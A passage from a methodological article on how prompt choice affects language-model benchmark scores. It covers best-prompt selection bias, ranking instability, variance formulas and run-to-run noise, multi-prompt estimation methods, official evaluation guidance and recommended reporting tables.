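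upward bias = cₖ · e · √(1 − r)

where e is the standard error of one score and r is the correlation between the errors of two prompts. The factor cₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for 3 prompts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.25 for 50. On GPQA Diamond, e is 2.8 points at 80% accuracy. With 20 equally good prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the best score would be about 3.7 points too high on average. If one prompt really is much better than the others, it wins without needing luck, and the bias is smaller.

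*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) simulated reporting the best prompt's score, using prompts of identical quality and a test of 500 questions. On average, the reported score was 1.5 points too high with 3 prompts to choose from and 4.0 points too high with 50. The paper also compared two equally good systems, one of which always had 3 prompts. The other came out ahead 86% of the time when it had 20 prompts and 94% of the time when it had 50. Ranking models by their best score can therefore reward whoever tried more prompts, unless every model gets the same search.

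The usual remedy is to choose the prompt using one group of questions and report its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this is necessary even though the model learns nothing from the first group, because the bias comes from the researcher's choice of prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 11 open models on MMLU-Pro's mathematics and law questions, with prompts from two search methods. The best score on the full set of questions was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. Most of that gap exists because the reference value is almost an average over the candidate prompts, not because of selection bias. Its formula gives the prompts nearly equal weight when their scores are this close together. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their figures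 can mix estimation error with differences between reporting rules.

A better indication of the bias is that reported accuracy was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower when the team repeatedly chose the best prompt on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, instead of using all the questions for both steps. Even this difference may slightly overstate the bias, because choosing on fewer questions sometimes means choosing a worse prompt.

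Selection bias can account for an entire reported improvement. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested 36 prompts for detecting toxic comments, 25 of them from prompt optimisers. They grouped the comments by the identities mentioned and scored each prompt by its accuracy on the group it handled worst. The best prompt improved on the original by 1.9 points. They then resampled the test comments and estimated that the best of 36 would appear to gain 2.7 points even if none were truly better. On another benchmark, for detecting contradictions between sentences, the best prompt gained more than chance would produce.

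The worst of several measured scores has the opposite bias and tends to be too low. It can also be a noisy basis for comparing prompts. On all three of Marchenko and Somov's benchmarks, chance alone raised the best prompt's worst-group accuracy about three times as much as its accuracy on the whole test, partly because each group contains only some of the test questions. The worst score across prompt sets is measured on the whole test, so the factor of three wouldn't apply to it.

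### How often the winning prompt changes

The prompt that wins on one sample of questions often loses on the next. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* tests 20 zero-shot prompts on three small open models, with five random samples of 50, 100 or 200 questions from each benchmark. These are the results for the largest samples:

| Model | Benchmark | Average rank correlation between samples | Different winners in five samples |
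|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | GSM8K | 0.88 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 0.60 | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini | MMLU | 0.82 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.67 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.86 | 4 |

Mistral had a different best prompt on MMLU in every sample. Even for Phi-3-mini on GSM8K, where the full rankings agreed most closely, three different prompts ranked first. The samples reliably separated the bad prompts from the good ones but did not reliably show which good prompt was best, as we would expect from sampling error. At 60% accuracy, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the leading prompts may well have been closer than that.

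The GSM8K results should be treated with some caution. A Qwen2.5-7B prompt selected on four samples and tested on the fifth averaged 31%, while Huang and colleagues got 90.6% from the same model with a chain-of-thought prompt and no exemplars. Answer extraction or a limit on reply length probably lowered the scores, so some of the instability could come from differences in how often prompts produce an answer that can be extracted.

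The paper suggests choosing the prompt with the highest value of

average score − z · (standard deviation across samples)/√(number of samples)

with z set to 1, which penalises prompts whose scores vary a lot. For Qwen on GSM8K with 50 questions, this raised accuracy on the remaining sample from 22.8% to 31.2%. For Mistral on MMLU with 100 questions, it lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 58.4%. Results varied so much between samples that neither change is convincing.

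An unstable winner matters less to someone who only wants the ceiling score, because prompts that nearly tie for first place all give about the same ceiling. It matters more when a paper recommends its winning prompt or explains why that wording works so well.

### Metrics for different users

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, argue that the right quantity depends on who is asking. They recommend the maximum over prompts for someone who will build one application around one prompt, and advise checking the chosen prompt on new questions. For developers presenting a new model, they recommend the average. For a product that has to handle many tasks and whose users write their own prompts, they propose a combined score. With accuracies between 0 and 1, it is

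saturation = 1 − (maximum − average)

combined score = saturation × maximum

Model A in the invented table has a saturation of 1 − (0.815 − 0.786) = 0.971 and a combined score of 0.791. Model B has a saturation of 0.990 and a combined score of 0.787. A stays ahead because its higher maximum outweighs the penalty for its larger gap between maximum and average.

Finding a better prompt can lower a model's combined score when its maximum is already far above its average. Falcon-Instruct 7B had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17 on a rhyming task, which gives a combined score of 0.32. With a maximum of 0.60 and the same average, its combined score would have been 0.34. Publishing the maximum and the average separately avoids this problem.

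Mizrahi and colleagues tested these metrics on about 5,000 rewordings of the instructions for 39 tasks from three benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo generated most of the rewordings, and people checked them. The main experiment covered 16 open models. To measure how well the instructions agreed on the order of the models, the team used Kendall's W, a rank correlation for more than two rankings:

W = 12 · Σᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄)²/(m²(n³ − n))

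Here m is the number of instructions, n the number of models, Rᵢ the sum of model i's ranks and R̄ the average of those sums. W is 1 if every instruction ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. In the invented table, A ranks first with three sets and second with two, so its ranks add up to 7, and B's add up to 8. W is then 12 × 0.5/(25 × 6) = 0.04, so there is almost no agreement among the five sets on how the two models rank.

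W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Changing the single word "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

For the vast majority of tasks, the top three models under the benchmark's original instruction were not the top three by average or maximum accuracy across rewordings. Models built on LLaMA could compete with those built on T5 when each had its best instruction, but they did worse on average because many rewordings cut their accuracy to almost zero.

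In a smaller test of four OpenAI models, the original instruction scored higher than the average rewording in 72.5% of cases. The original may be better written. The models may also have seen it in training, and Mizrahi and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did better on instructions from their training data than on new wordings written by people. If that is the reason, a widely copied prompt becomes less representative of other wordings the longer people use it.

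The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to today's chain-of-thought benchmarks, because the models are old, the experiments varied instructions, not exemplars, and two of the three benchmarks required an exact match. Each instruction was tested on only 100 questions, so sampling error must account for some of the reordering. The choice between average and maximum doesn't depend on these limitations, though, because a model can have a high maximum and a low average under any scoring rule.

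### The argument for several prompt sets

The case for testing more than one prompt set rests on four premises:

- A model's score depends on the prompt set.
- Several prompt sets are equally defensible.
- The dependence can change the conclusion that readers draw.
- The extra cost is bearable.

One could reject the first premise for current models. Much of the measured sensitivity to prompts was an artefact of crude scoring, and exemplars have little effect on many strong models' average accuracy in mathematics. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, by changing the test questions without changing the correct answers. For each type of change, the table gives the largest loss of accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

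| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing is the nearest equivalent to replacing one reasonable prompt with another, and it lowered the scores of three of these four models by half a point or less. GPT-5's score fell much more, but it ran with minimal reasoning. Typos lowered scores more than paraphrasing did, though no careful evaluator would put them in a prompt on purpose. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only slightly. It reduced Claude's average loss across three word-level changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

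Romanou and colleagues also report that changes to the prompt account for about half of the variance in most open models' results, and for more than a quarter in the commercial models' results. These shares describe whether individual answers switch between right and wrong. Such switches can cancel out over a whole benchmark, so benchmark scores don't necessarily vary as much. They ran each prompt only once, so the shares also include some ordinary randomness in the replies.

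The choice of exemplars changes the scores of weaker models and base models, but it might have little effect on the strongest models. An evaluator can only find out by testing at least two prompt sets. If the scores are close, publishing them would let readers place more trust in the usual single score.

The benchmark-standard prompt is worth including because everyone else has used it, but that doesn't make it more representative than other prompts. It uses Annotator A's exemplars, which Wei and colleagues did not select by score, and another co-author's rationales for the same questions scored higher on GSM8K.

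A more serious problem is that "reasonable" has no clear boundary, so an evaluator could choose sets that favour a particular model. Minor disagreements about what to include may not matter much. In Mizrahi and colleagues' experiment, checkers rejected 10% to 16% of the machine-written rewordings, but including them barely changed the model rankings. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings with and without them was at least 0.95 for every metric, excluding one task whose scoring program seems to have been faulty. Deliberate selection is harder to rule out, and the best protection is to fix the rule for choosing exemplars before seeing any scores.

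Some prompt sets also deserve less weight than others. Exemplars in the style of competition mathematics may be a poor match for GSM8K, and an evaluator can exclude them for that reason before seeing any scores. Excluding them after they give an unwelcome result would be another form of selection.

### Large gaps and frozen prompts

The third premise doesn't hold for every comparison. Small gaps can reverse, as some did on HELM, but if one model leads by 15 points and the spread across prompt sets is 2 points, a single set is enough to rank the two. In *Brittlebench*, a single type of change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. However, a swap between two adjacent models is enough to count as a change, and some of those models may have had nearly equal scores.

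Freezing the prompt gives every model the same conditions, but it cancels only the prompt effects that are the same for every model. With set 4 in the invented table, A scores 4.1 points below its average and B scores 1.0 below its own. Sharing the prompt removes the one point that both models lose, but A's additional loss of 3.1 points remains. An evaluator who had frozen set 4 would find B ahead by 3 points, and would find the same in every rerun if the replies didn't vary. The agreement between runs would look like precision, even though another set could have put A ahead.

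Huang and colleagues found that shared exemplars can affect methods differently. When they damaged the exemplars, for instance by deleting or reordering steps, two methods that focus the model on very short reasoning lost the most accuracy, especially in mathematics, while ordinary chain-of-thought prompting usually lost little. The number of exemplars also mattered. A method that writes an outline before filling in the details beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on CommonsenseQA with 4, 8 or 12 exemplars, but apparently not with one. Damaged exemplars are an extreme case, and two carefully checked lists of exemplars would probably differ less in their effects.

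Kostiuk and Enevoldsen found that a default prompt can overstate one model's performance and understate another's. In *One prompt is not enough* (2026), they tested six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. They used language models to help write about 40 prompts for each of 11 datasets. Most of the models had published scores above the median of their scores across these prompts, but one model family's published scores were far below it on some datasets. Giving one model its best prompts while the others kept their defaults moved it from fifth place to third.

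Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare picking the prompt with the best score to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries several analyses and publishes the most favourable result. It doesn't have to be deliberate, since a developer may report the score from whichever prompt worked best during development. Their leaderboard lets contributors supply their own prompts, which makes the problem worse than on a leaderboard where everyone uses the same prompt.

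### The cost of more prompt sets

Running every question with five prompt sets requires five times as many replies as running it with one. On GSM8K, that is 6,595 replies per model instead of 1,319. The cost can be trivial when answers are short. Marchenko and Somov spent $89.82 on all their model queries, which covered 89 prompts on three test sets of roughly 3,000 to 5,000 examples, and tests on two further models. But they limited replies to 16 tokens, and a reasoning model may write thousands. Mizrahi and colleagues left GPT-4 out of their main experiment because running it on everything would have cost thousands of dollars.

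The objection is therefore partly valid for expensive models, but an evaluator doesn't have to run every prompt set on every question, because statistical methods can estimate the full results from a fraction of the replies. Some evaluators also already generate several replies per question. The Olmo 3 team samples eight for GSM8K, and could get the same total by sampling two with each of four prompt sets. The evaluator would learn a little less about how replies to any one prompt vary, but could estimate how much the prompt affects the score.

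The expense of extra runs is an even weaker reason for evaluators who report a ceiling score to leave out the scores from other prompts. They already have those scores from searching for the best prompt and can publish them without further runs.

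## Testing and reporting several prompt sets

An evaluator has to set a rule for which prompts are acceptable before seeing any test scores. For GSM8K, the rule might require eight training problems with solutions of two to eight steps, each with a correct answer and an ending from which that answer can be extracted automatically. It might allow rationales from the dataset, other people or a model. The evaluator then draws prompt sets at random from all those the rule allows. Publishing the random seed (the number that starts a program's random draws) lets others repeat the draw.

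The average score then estimates the model's accuracy across all prompts that satisfy the rule. Readers can see the rule and judge whether it is too narrow or too loose. The evaluator should also choose the number of sets in advance, because someone who keeps adding sets until a favoured model leads will sometimes succeed by luck.

The evaluator can also run the benchmark's standard prompt, but should report its score separately from the average because that prompt was not chosen at random.

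### Changing one thing at a time

Prompt sets can differ in the source of their rationales, the order of their exemplars and their template. If all of these change at once, the scores can't show which change mattered. Fu and colleagues gained 4 points just by replacing "Q:" with "Question:", which is as much as some teams have gained from better exemplars. Suppose an evaluator gets these invented accuracies, in per cent:

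| Rationales | Template 1 | Template 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 78 | 82 |
| Model-written | 80 | 84 |

Model-written rationales add 2 points and template 2 adds 4. Someone who tested only human-written rationales with template 1 and model-written rationales with template 2 would find a 6-point gain and might credit all of it to the rationales. If model-written rationales with template 2 scored 79 instead of 84, they would help with template 1 but hurt with template 2, so a single figure for their effect would be misleading.

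The number of runs in a full grid grows quickly. Three sources, two orders and two templates already require 12 runs per model. Evaluators can use fewer runs by drawing five exemplar sets in random order under one template, then rerunning one or two of them with a different order and a different template. The reruns give a rough idea of how much order and template matter.

Evaluators should test every model with every prompt set. If model A is tested with sets 1 to 5 and model B with sets 6 to 10, A may score higher because its sets were better. The evaluator should also keep one record per reply, with the model, prompt set, template, question, run number, full text, extracted answer and mark. These records let the evaluator compare models question by question, and rescore old replies if the extraction rule turns out to be faulty.

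### How the error shrinks with more sets

Suppose an evaluator runs k prompt sets on the same n questions and averages the results. The average may be too high or too low because of which sets came up, because of which questions are on the test, or because some sets happened to suit some questions. If the sets and questions are random draws,

variance of the average = σ²(prompt)/k + σ²(item)/n + σ²(prompt × item)/(k · n)

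The prompt variance measures how much accuracy differs between sets, and the item variance measures how much questions differ in difficulty. The last term is the interaction between sets and questions, which is large when a set helps with some questions and hurts with others. With one reply per question, this term also includes the randomness of the replies. The square root of the total is the standard error of the average.

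On GSM8K, the item error at 80% accuracy is 1.1 points. Model A in the invented five-set table had a prompt spread of 2.6 points. With one prompt set, the total error is √(1.1² + 2.6²), or about 2.8 points. With five, it is √(1.1² + 2.6²/5), or about 1.6. (Both inputs already include some of the interaction, so these totals are slightly too high.)

| Prompt sets | Total error (points) |
|---|---|
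| 1 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.2 |

Doubling the number of questions while keeping one prompt set would reduce the error only from 2.8 to 2.7 points. Testing a second prompt set on the original questions would require the same number of replies as doubling the questions, but would reduce the error to 2.1 points.

Running extra prompt sets helps little when a model is less sensitive to prompts. With a prompt spread of 0.5 points, the error is 1.2 points with one set and 1.1 with five. On GPQA Diamond, the small number of questions limits the benefit. The item error alone is 2.8 points at 80% accuracy, so with a prompt spread of 2.6 points, five sets reduce the total error only from 3.8 points to 3.0.

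Five sets also give only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, a measured spread of 2.6 points from five sets is compatible with a true spread from about 1.6 to 7.5 points. Evaluators should therefore be cautious about using five sets to claim that one model is more sensitive to prompts than another.

### The difference between two models

In the invented table, A's scores minus B's are −1.5, 3.5, 0.5, −3.0 and 1.0 points. The average difference is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 2.5. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 1.1. For a 95% interval, the evaluator multiplies the standard error by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because a standard deviation estimated from only five differences is uncertain. The interval runs from about −3.0 to 3.2 points, so either model could be ahead by up to about 3 points on average across all acceptable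 prompts.

This interval applies only to the questions on the test. A claim about similar new questions must also account for item error. If the two models' results on GSM8K questions have a correlation of 0.5, the item error of the difference is about 1.1 points, and the combined standard error rises to about 1.6.

If the variation between sets stayed the same, excluding zero from the interval would take nine sets for a lead of 2 points and 27 for a lead of 1 point. With only two sets, the multiplier is 12.7, which makes the interval far too wide to be useful.

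In the invented table, using the same sets for both models lowers the standard error only from 1.2 to 1.1, because a set that is good for A often isn't good for B. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, found the same problem with real models. Across different choices of exemplars, the correlations between models' scores on two commonsense benchmarks were fairly low. The correlation between Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 72B was clearly negative, meaning that exemplars that raised one model's score tended to lower the other's.

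### Separating prompt effects from run-to-run noise

When a model's output is sampled at random, its score varies between runs of the same prompt. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each with different seeds. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs, but their detailed results suggest that these figures are too high. In those results, the standard deviation is at most 8.9 points on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and mostly below 2 on MATH-500. The figure of 15 may be the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

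For a small model that DeepSeek trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the standard deviation was 4.8 points on AIME and 0.3 on MATH-500. If an evaluator ran that model once with each of five prompt sets on AIME, the scores would typically have a spread of almost 5 points even if the prompts made no difference at all. Running each set r times makes it possible to subtract the noise:

σ²(prompt) ≈ variance of the prompt averages − (variance between runs)/r

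Suppose the evaluator runs each set four times, and the averages for the sets have a standard deviation of 3.0 points. If runs of the same set have a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the estimated prompt variance is 3.0² − 4.8²/4 = 3.24, so the prompts account for a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the estimated variance is zero or negative, the data show no prompt effect beyond the noise.

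Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. The ten runs can use different prompt sets. If the prompt spread is 2 points and the noise is 4.8, the average of ten runs with one prompt set has an error of 2.5 points, not counting item error. Using five sets with two runs each reduces the error to 1.8 points, and using ten sets with one run each reduces it to 1.6. Running five sets twice each is a reasonable compromise, because the repeats also make it possible to measure the noise.

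Noise this large can easily look like progress. The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the first of these models on AIME 2024, it averaged 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for the model it was built from.

Some variation comes from the computers and software. The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, even after averaging over seeds. Switching between two evaluation libraries did not change one model's score but lowered another's from 22.2% to 17.7%. Each score comes from three runs of 30 problems, so that drop is a difference of four correct answers, which chance could easily produce.

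Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the noise. In *Less Is More*, Cázares (2026) had models decide whether one algebraic law implies another. Two runs with the same prompt, a temperature of zero and a fixed seed scored 73.9% and 79.7%. These percentages match 51 and 55 correct answers out of 69, the size of one of the study's test sets, so the gap was probably four correct answers.

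One cause is that companies process many users' requests together, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). How requests are grouped can slightly change the rounding in the model's calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this may change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply can then differ.

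The company that runs the model can matter even more. In Cázares's tests, Gemma 4 31B scored about 53% through a service that turned off its reasoning mode and 85% through another, though the second score came from only 20 problems. An evaluator who ran different prompts through different services could mistake such a gap for an effect of the prompts.

### Getting more from fewer replies

An evaluator who can run each model only once can still vary the prompts within that run. In instance-level randomisation, which Li and colleagues propose, every question gets its own random draw of exemplars, instructions and layout. A poor prompt set used for the whole run would lower results on many questions at once, but with a separate draw for each question, the effects of good and bad prompts largely cancel out.

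With a prompt spread of 2.6 points and 1,319 separate draws, the variance formula gives a prompt error of only 2.6/√1,319, or 0.07 points. The total error on GSM8K falls from 2.8 points to about 1.1, for the same number of replies. Nori and colleagues also drew new random exemplars for each medical question. Li and colleagues report that their method produces scores as stable as the average of several fixed-prompt runs, with less than half the computation.

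GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were each run eight times on three benchmarks, with different exemplars each time. The best and worst runs differed by up to 12 points, and the difference was statistically significant in every case. However, this test overstates the significance because it compares the most extreme of the 28 possible pairs of runs. Two of the benchmarks also had only 100 questions.

Drawing new exemplars for each question gives a good estimate of the average score but hides the spread, so the evaluator can't tell how badly the model would do with an unlucky prompt. It may also slow the evaluation, because the software can't reuse its work on the exemplars from one question to the next. All models should get the same exemplars for a given question, so that differences in exemplars don't add noise to the comparison.

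*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method that estimates the whole distribution of scores from partial data. The evaluator fills in only a small part of a grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each question. A program repeatedly picks one of the prompts with the fewest results so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions, so that no prompt or question gets left out.

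A statistical model from educational testing then predicts the missing results. In its basic form, each prompt i has a strength θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and

probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^(βⱼ − θᵢ))

A prompt with strength 1 has a 73% chance of success on a question of difficulty 0, but a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. A prompt's estimated score is the sum of its correct answers so far and the predicted probabilities for the remaining questions, divided by the total number of questions. If a prompt has produced 15 correct answers to 20 questions, and the probabilities for the other 980 add up to 700, its estimated score is 715/1,000, or 71.5%.

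On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the distribution of scores across 100 prompt templates using as many replies as two single-template runs. They suggest using the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th for an inexperienced user. Unlike the highest and lowest scores, these percentiles don't keep moving apart as the evaluator adds prompts.

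The basic model assumes that a stronger prompt helps with every question. If a set of geometry exemplars helps with geometry and hurts with algebra, the predictions for both subjects will be wrong. Maia Polo and colleagues allow for extra information about prompts and questions, but the model still reduces it to the same two numbers, so adding it doesn't fully solve this problem. With only five prompt sets, running all of them in full is simpler and avoids the assumption.

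### Reusing other people's results

An evaluator can also test a design on existing data before paying for new model outputs. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) provides about 250 million outputs, with the prompt and score for each. It takes 100 questions from each of 78 datasets and varies the instructions, the labels and separators of the answer options, the order of the options, and whether the prompt includes five exemplars or none. This gives more than 6,500 versions of each question. Someone planning to use five prompts could repeatedly draw five from these records and see how much their average score differs from the average over all the prompts.

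Sharing the collection makes sense because producing it took about 5,000 GPU hours, which would cost over $25,000 on rented machines. But it covers only multiple-choice questions and open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about chain-of-thought prompts for today's best models.

Some of the variation also comes from unusual prompts. OLMo's accuracy on one commonsense benchmark ranged from 1% to 99% across prompt arrangements. One arrangement puts the correct option first, so a model that always picked the first option would get a perfect score with it and might score close to zero with another. This could explain much of the range, and an evaluator would probably exclude that arrangement from the acceptable prompts.

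Including five exemplars made scores less sensitive to the rest of the prompt, but scores still varied by more than 20 points across prompts in every dataset the team plotted. When the team searched for a good prompt with a limited number of trials, choosing each part independently, such as the best instruction and the best separator, worked better than choosing the best complete prompt seen so far. This suggests that the effects of different parts of a prompt often roughly add up, which supports testing them separately.

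### Rank intervals

Comparing 15 models in pairs gives 105 differences, too many for most readers to follow. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, turn such comparisons into a range of plausible ranks for each model. They test every pair on the same questions and correct for the number of tests. If three of the 15 models are significantly better than a given model and seven are significantly worse, its range is 4th to 8th.

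They applied this to PromptEval's MMLU results, which cover 15 models, 57 subjects and 100 prompts. In high-school macroeconomics, the models formed several distinct groups. In abstract algebra, the data couldn't separate any of them, so a table ranking them from 1 to 15 would have been meaningless.

Neuhof and Benjamini averaged each question's results over the 100 prompts before running the tests. Their intervals therefore account for the choice of questions but not the choice of prompts. An evaluator with only a few prompt sets should include the variation between sets in each paired test. In the invented table, neither A nor B is significantly better, so each would have a rank of 1 to 2.

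### One developer's prompt-sensitivity figures

Some developers already measure how much scores vary with the prompt. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on an open reasoning model, includes tests with several prompts that differ in wording, level of detail, position of the problem and answer format. NVIDIA averaged each prompt's results over eight seeds, then took the standard deviation of those averages. The table gives this prompt spread in percentage points.

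| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

NVIDIA concludes that its model is stable, which seems fair. But Qwen3 has the smaller spread on two of the four benchmarks, and both models' spreads may be mostly noise. Averaging eight runs divides the run-to-run standard deviation by √8, so noise of just 1.2 points per run would produce a spread of 0.42 even if the prompts had no effect. To produce GPT-OSS's spread of 1.91, noise would have to reach 5.4 points per run. At that model's accuracy on GPQA, randomness in its replies can't add more than about 3.2 points of noise per run, even on the 198-question Diamond subset, so prompts probably do affect its scores.

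In the report's main table, Nemotron scores 73.0% on GPQA and GPT-OSS 71.5%. If prompts affect the two models independently, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2 points, and GPT-OSS would score higher with roughly one prompt in five. The main table doesn't include the spread, so readers need the appendix to work this out. NVIDIA also used other developers' published scores where they were available, so the two scores may not come from the same prompts.

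The report doesn't give the number of prompts, which readers need to judge how precise the spreads are. The sensitivity table also covers only models after their final training. NVIDIA tested its base model with eight exemplars on GSM8K and four on MATH, and the choice of exemplars is most likely to matter for base models.

### Official guidance

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. Its July 2026 guidance is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. It asks them to:

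- record the model version, the company serving it, the exact version of the code, the prompt templates, and the settings for generating and scoring replies;
- keep full logs of inputs and outputs, including those of any judge model;
- run several trials per question and report a standard error or an interval;
- document every change to a prompt, with the reason for it and its effect on the results.

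The network also recommends preregistration as best practice, in which evaluators write down and approve their plan before testing begins. That plan could naturally include the rule for which prompts are acceptable.

The guidance requires the same scoring for every model but lets evaluators adapt the prompts if they want to know what each model can do at its best. It doesn't specifically call for results from several prompt sets, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still publish one score from one prompt.

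The network suggests that evaluators who tune their prompts start by using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and keeping the other 20% to 30% for the final score. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions for the final score, with a standard error of 5 to 6 points at 80% accuracy. The network adds that the right split varies and that the absolute number of questions matters more. Someone who draws prompt sets by a fixed rule and reports the average can use every question for the final score, because there is nothing to tune.

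Cázares's results show why a separate sample matters. The best of more than 40 prompts scored 79.3% on the study's main test set, about 20 points above the baseline. On the competition's official benchmark, that prompt scored below the baseline, while a simpler one still scored above it.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of its own voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026. One of the draft's three parts covers how to analyze and report results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The comment period ended in March, but in July the international guidance still referred evaluators to the draft for more detail.

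A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, applies a statistical method called a generalised linear mixed model to the results of 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. The method splits the variation in results into its sources and estimates how hard each question is. An evaluator with results for each question from several prompt sets could include the prompt set as one of those sources and estimate all the terms of the variance formula together.

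According to the international guidance, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to demonstrate internal and external validity. Internal validity means the test supports the conclusion drawn from it, and external validity means the result holds outside the test. A score that depends heavily on one set of exemplars would be weak evidence of either.

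### What to report

A full report can fit into one short table, with the prompts and item-level results in separate files. The example uses the scores from the invented five-set table, and its other details are also invented.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule for acceptable prompts | Eight GSM8K training problems with correct solutions of two to eight steps; fixed before testing |
| Prompt sets | Five random draws under one template; full text and seed published |
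| Model and settings | Version, provider, test dates, temperature, reasoning effort, limit on reply length |
| Scoring | Extraction rule published; unreadable replies: A 0.4%, B 0.6% |
| Runs | Two per prompt set; standard deviation between runs 0.5 points |
| Average and prompt spread | A: 78.6%, 2.6 points; B: 78.5%, 0.8 points |
| Lowest and highest scores | A: 74.5% and 81.5%; B: 77.5% and 79.5% |
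| Paired difference, A minus B | 0.1 points; 95% interval −3.0 to 3.2, for these questions |
| Benchmark-standard prompt | A: 79.0%; B: 78.5%; not included in the average |
| Item-level results | One row per reply, in a public file |

An evaluator who can't run many prompt sets can run two and publish both scores. Two scores are too few for a useful interval, but they can reveal an unstable ranking. In the invented table, the leading model differs between the two sets in six of the ten possible pairs. If even two runs are too many, a single run with separate exemplars for each question gives a better estimate of the average score than a single fixed prompt, and the report should state that this one run can't show the spread.

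| What to report on a tight budget | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts and how the evaluator chose them | Two random draws; full text published |
| Score with each prompt set | Set 1: A 78.0%, B 79.5%; set 2: A 81.5%, B 78.0% |
| Whether the order of the models changes | Yes, so no ranking of A and B |
| Model, settings and scoring | Version, provider, temperature, reply limit, extraction rule, share of unreadable replies |
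| Item-level results | One row per reply, in a public file |
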